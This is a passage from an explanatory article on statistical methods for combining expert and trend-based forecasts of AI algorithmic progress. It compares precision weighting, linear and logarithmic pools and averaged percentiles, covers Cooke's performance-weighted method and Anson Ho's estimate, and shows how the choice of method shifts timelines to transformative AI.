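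2. Convert every estimate to orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, and note what probability each interval covers. In a normal distribution, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean, and a 90% interval extends 1.64.
3. Remove shared evidence. If the experts started from a published trend, keep only what they added to it.
4. Widen the intervals to allow for doubts about the methods behind them. A fitted interval usually assumes that its equation is right.
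5. Combine the distributions, with equal weights unless there is a good record of each source's accuracy.
6. Calculate the forecast under each source separately as well as under the combination, and report all of them.

### Two published ranges

The ranges in Hadshar's comparison can serve as an example. Epoch AI's 80% range, from the trend in computer vision, is 0.21 to 0.65 OOM per year. The superforecasters' 90% range, from the 2022 tournament, is 0.09 to 0.2 OOM per year. The example skips the third and fourth steps at first, to isolate the effect of the weights. It illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't give a current rate for language models.

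If both ranges are normal distributions, the trend has a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.172, while the superforecasters have a mean of 0.145 and a standard deviation of 0.033. One common method weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation. The superforecasters then get about 96% of the weight:

0.96 × 0.145 + 0.04 × 0.43 = 0.16

The other method is an equal-weight mixture. It amounts to tossing a coin to choose a source and then drawing a rate from that source's distribution. The mean is halfway between the two, at 0.29. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, gives the variance of such a mixture, where μ is a source's mean and σ its standard deviation:

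variance = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4

Here the first term is 0.015 and the second is 0.020, so more than half of the variance comes from disagreement between the sources. Precision weighting has no term for this disagreement, so its result would be just as narrow if the two means were ten times as far apart.

Precision weighting works well for sources with known, independent errors, such as two thermometers. The width of the superforecasters' range doesn't measure how wrong they might be, because the range isn't a true 90% interval for the rate and doesn't show the disagreement among them. Precision weighting still gives the range 96% of the weight, only because it is narrow. The range would have to be about five times as wide for the two sources to count equally.

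The fourth step makes a large difference here. If a forecaster adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM per year to each source, to allow for flaws in how people produced the numbers, the superforecasters' weight falls from 96% to 63% and the precision-weighted rate rises from 0.16 to 0.25 OOM per year. That allowance is modest, given that the main estimates for language models run from 0.3 to 1.2 OOM per year.

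There is also good reason to distrust narrow ranges from experts in general. Cooke's data cover 530 experts in many fields, who gave ranges for quantities whose true values the researchers could check. Only 140 of the experts gave probabilities that matched the outcomes closely enough to pass a standard statistical test.

### Evidence counted twice

The two sources also overlap, since many of the tournament's forecasters extrapolated from OpenAI's record of progress on ImageNet. Statisticians have a formula for combining sources with correlated errors, but it makes the result worse in this example. If the correlation is 0.5, the formula gives the superforecasters 107% of the weight and the trend minus 7%, for a combined rate of about 0.125, which is below the centre of both ranges. This happens because the formula assumes that the superforecasters' error is tiny, so it uses the trend only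 to correct their estimate.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that methods that ignore correlations between forecasts have often beaten methods that estimate them, because the estimates are poor. Removing the overlap by hand is usually better. The superforecasters' median answers imply 0.19 OOM per year, about 83% of the 0.23 trend that many of them started from, so their own contribution is a discount of roughly one sixth. Applying that discount to the newer trend of 0.43 gives 0.83 × 0.43, or 0.36 OOM per year (2.3x).

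This figure is higher than either method's estimate because the older, slower ImageNet trend is no longer treated as the forecasters' opinion. It may still be too low for language models, since part of the discount reflected declining interest in ImageNet.

### Ways of pooling

An equal-weight mixture is the simplest case of a linear pool, which averages the probabilities that different sources give to each outcome. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes its forecasts of inflation and economic growth this way.

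*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that a linear pool is too wide if every expert's range is already the right width. It also notes that the ordinary linear pool can suit overconfident experts because the extra width offsets their overconfidence, which is a fair argument for using it here. But *Forecast combinations* warns that the pool may stay overconfident if overconfident experts agree with one another. Pooling several trends fitted to much the same models would have this problem.

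A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives confident sources much more influence. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an event a 99.9% chance and another gives it 50%. The linear pool gives about 75% and the logarithmic pool about 97%. The higher figure makes sense if both experts are well calibrated, since the second has no evidence either way. If the first expert is overconfident, most of the error carries over into the logarithmic pool's estimate.

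Forecasters can also combine the two distributions by averaging their 5th percentiles, their 50th percentiles and so on. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that this gives the same mean as a linear pool but always a narrower distribution, and argues that it can produce a better forecast.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) call averaging experts' percentiles a severe mistake. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke later tested the method on 49 expert panels. The averaged percentiles failed a statistical test of accuracy in 28 of them, compared with two for equal-weight linear pools.

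Hadshar's medians of percentiles can mislead in much the same way.

The table applies each method to the two published ranges.

| Method | Mean (OOM per year) | 80% interval | Chance that the rate exceeds 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 0.43 | 0.21 to 0.65 | 50% |
| Superforecasters alone | 0.145 | 0.10 to 0.19 | almost none |
| Precision weighting | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.20 | almost none |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.21 | almost none |
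| Averaged percentiles | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.42 | 8% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.11 to 0.57 | 25% |

The logarithmic pool has the same mean as precision weighting, even though its nominal weights are equal. Only the linear pool still assigns substantial probability to the measured trend being right. The linear pool's distribution has a sharp peak near 0.145 and a low, broad hump around 0.43, so its mean of 0.29 is not an especially likely rate.

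### Weights from track records

Weighting experts by past accuracy avoids relying on their stated confidence. In Cooke's method, the best-known version, experts give ranges for the quantities of interest and for calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. One such question asked how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. Experts whose ranges are statistically accurate and narrow get more weight in a linear pool.

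Cooke and his co-authors tested this by using about 80% of each panel's calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pools. The weighted pool scored better than the equal-weight pool in 42 of 49 panels. Its statistical accuracy was slightly lower, but its ranges were much narrower.

The result is strong, but it comes from the method's developer and concerns the calibration questions, which may be easier than the questions people want answered. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges that a true test on new questions is rarely possible. *Forecast combinations* finds that equal weights are often hard to beat in economic and business forecasting, where short records make estimated weights unreliable.

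For algorithmic progress, the records are even shorter. Cooke recommends about ten calibration questions, but the tournament's question on training efficiency still has no measured answer. Researchers could create more questions with measured answers by retraining models. For example, they could ask experts how much compute the methods of 2023 would need to match a particular newer model, then run the experiment. They could score a trend by fitting it only to models released before some date and checking its predictions for later ones. Until someone does this, equal weights are the sensible default.

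The ground beef question also shows why it helps to ask for whole distributions. The true answer was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across all the panels, averaging medians typically produced an error 1.46 times as large as pooling the distributions first, even with equal weights.

### Ho's personal estimate

One way to combine the evidence is by informed judgement, without a formula, as Anson Ho did for Epoch AI. He reviewed the main fitted trends for language models, whose central values run from about 3x to 20x a year. His best guess was 10x a year (1.0 OOM per year), with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x (0.3 to 1.7 OOM per year).

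Ho's guess counts all training compute, including post-training. The fitted results mostly miss post-training, and there is too little public data to fit a trend for it. Ho also uses judgement to allow for flaws in the fits, such as models tuned to benchmarks and extreme rates based on a few models.

His interval, 2x to 50x, is the same range that he and his colleagues reported for their combined scale of 38 benchmarks. They gave it as a 95% interval covering differences between model families, but he gives it only 80%. If the distribution is normal on a logarithmic scale, his standard deviation is about 1.5 times as large as theirs. He is applying the fourth step of the procedure by trusting the range less than its stated 95% suggests.

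Nobody else can check how he arrived at 10x, because he doesn't say how much he added for post-training or subtracted for benchmark tuning. A reader who disagrees with either adjustment can't correct the total. What he cites is also stronger evidence against slow progress than for 10x. The comparison he cites between GPT-3 and a recent small model implies only 2x to 5x a year, and he says the evidence doesn't justify confidence in any particular number.

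Ho based his guess on the fitted trends and co-wrote two of the studies behind them, so a forecaster should use his guess in place of those trends. Averaging it with them would count the same records twice. Precision weighting, which favors narrower ranges, can give a cautious source far too little weight. If a forecaster used it to combine Ho's range with the superforecasters', Ho's would get less than 0.5% of the weight, simply because he admits much more uncertainty.

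### Dividing the work

It often makes more sense to use benchmark trends and expert judgement for different questions than to pool them as competing answers to the same one. Trends are the better source for the past rate, since experts asked about it will mostly repeat trends they have read. Experts are more useful for judging whether the past rate will persist, what unpublished methods will add, and how much benchmarks understate or overstate progress, none of which can be determined from the benchmark records.

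For example, a forecaster might start from the pre-training trend for language models, which is also 0.43 OOM per year. Suppose experts think that post-training adds 0.30 and that the total will continue at 80% of its past pace. These two numbers are invented, but the calculation would be:

(0.43 + 0.30) × 0.8 = 0.58 OOM per year, or 3.8x

The rate would be 2.3x if the experts instead expected half the past pace, and 6.3x if they expected progress to speed up by 10%. Readers can see which judgement matters and replace it, which they can't do with a single overall guess.

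The questions should match what each person knows. Company researchers could say whether an unreleased method has at least halved the compute needed for a large training run. Superforecasters may be better placed to judge how often such trends slow down, but given their record of underestimating AI progress, any reduction they propose to the projected rate should be checked. Each person should give percentiles for the quantity itself, such as the ratio of the future rate to the past rate.

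### What to report

A single combined rate can hide the disagreement that matters most to a reader. Take the earlier example of a capability six orders of magnitude of effective compute away, with training compute growing by 0.2 a year. The two published ranges then give these forecasts:

| Source of the rate | Median wait | Chance of arrival within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 9.5 years | 57% |
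| Superforecasters | 17 years | almost none |
| Precision weighting | 17 years | almost none |
| Equal-weight mixture | 15 years | 28% |

Using only the mixture's mean rate of 0.29 would give 12 years and hide that one source implies a much shorter wait and the other a much longer one. The 28% chance of an early arrival is more useful to someone who has to prepare for one, but it is an equally weighted average of 57% from one source and almost zero from the other. New evidence about which source to trust could raise or lower it substantially.

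The same method works on the output of a full forecasting model. The Direct Approach model produces one forecast with Epoch AI's default inputs and another with the superforecasters' inputs. Weighting the two equally gives a 54% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 73% by 2100. The two sets of inputs also differ on spending, so showing the effect of the algorithmic rate alone would require rerunning the model with only that input changed.
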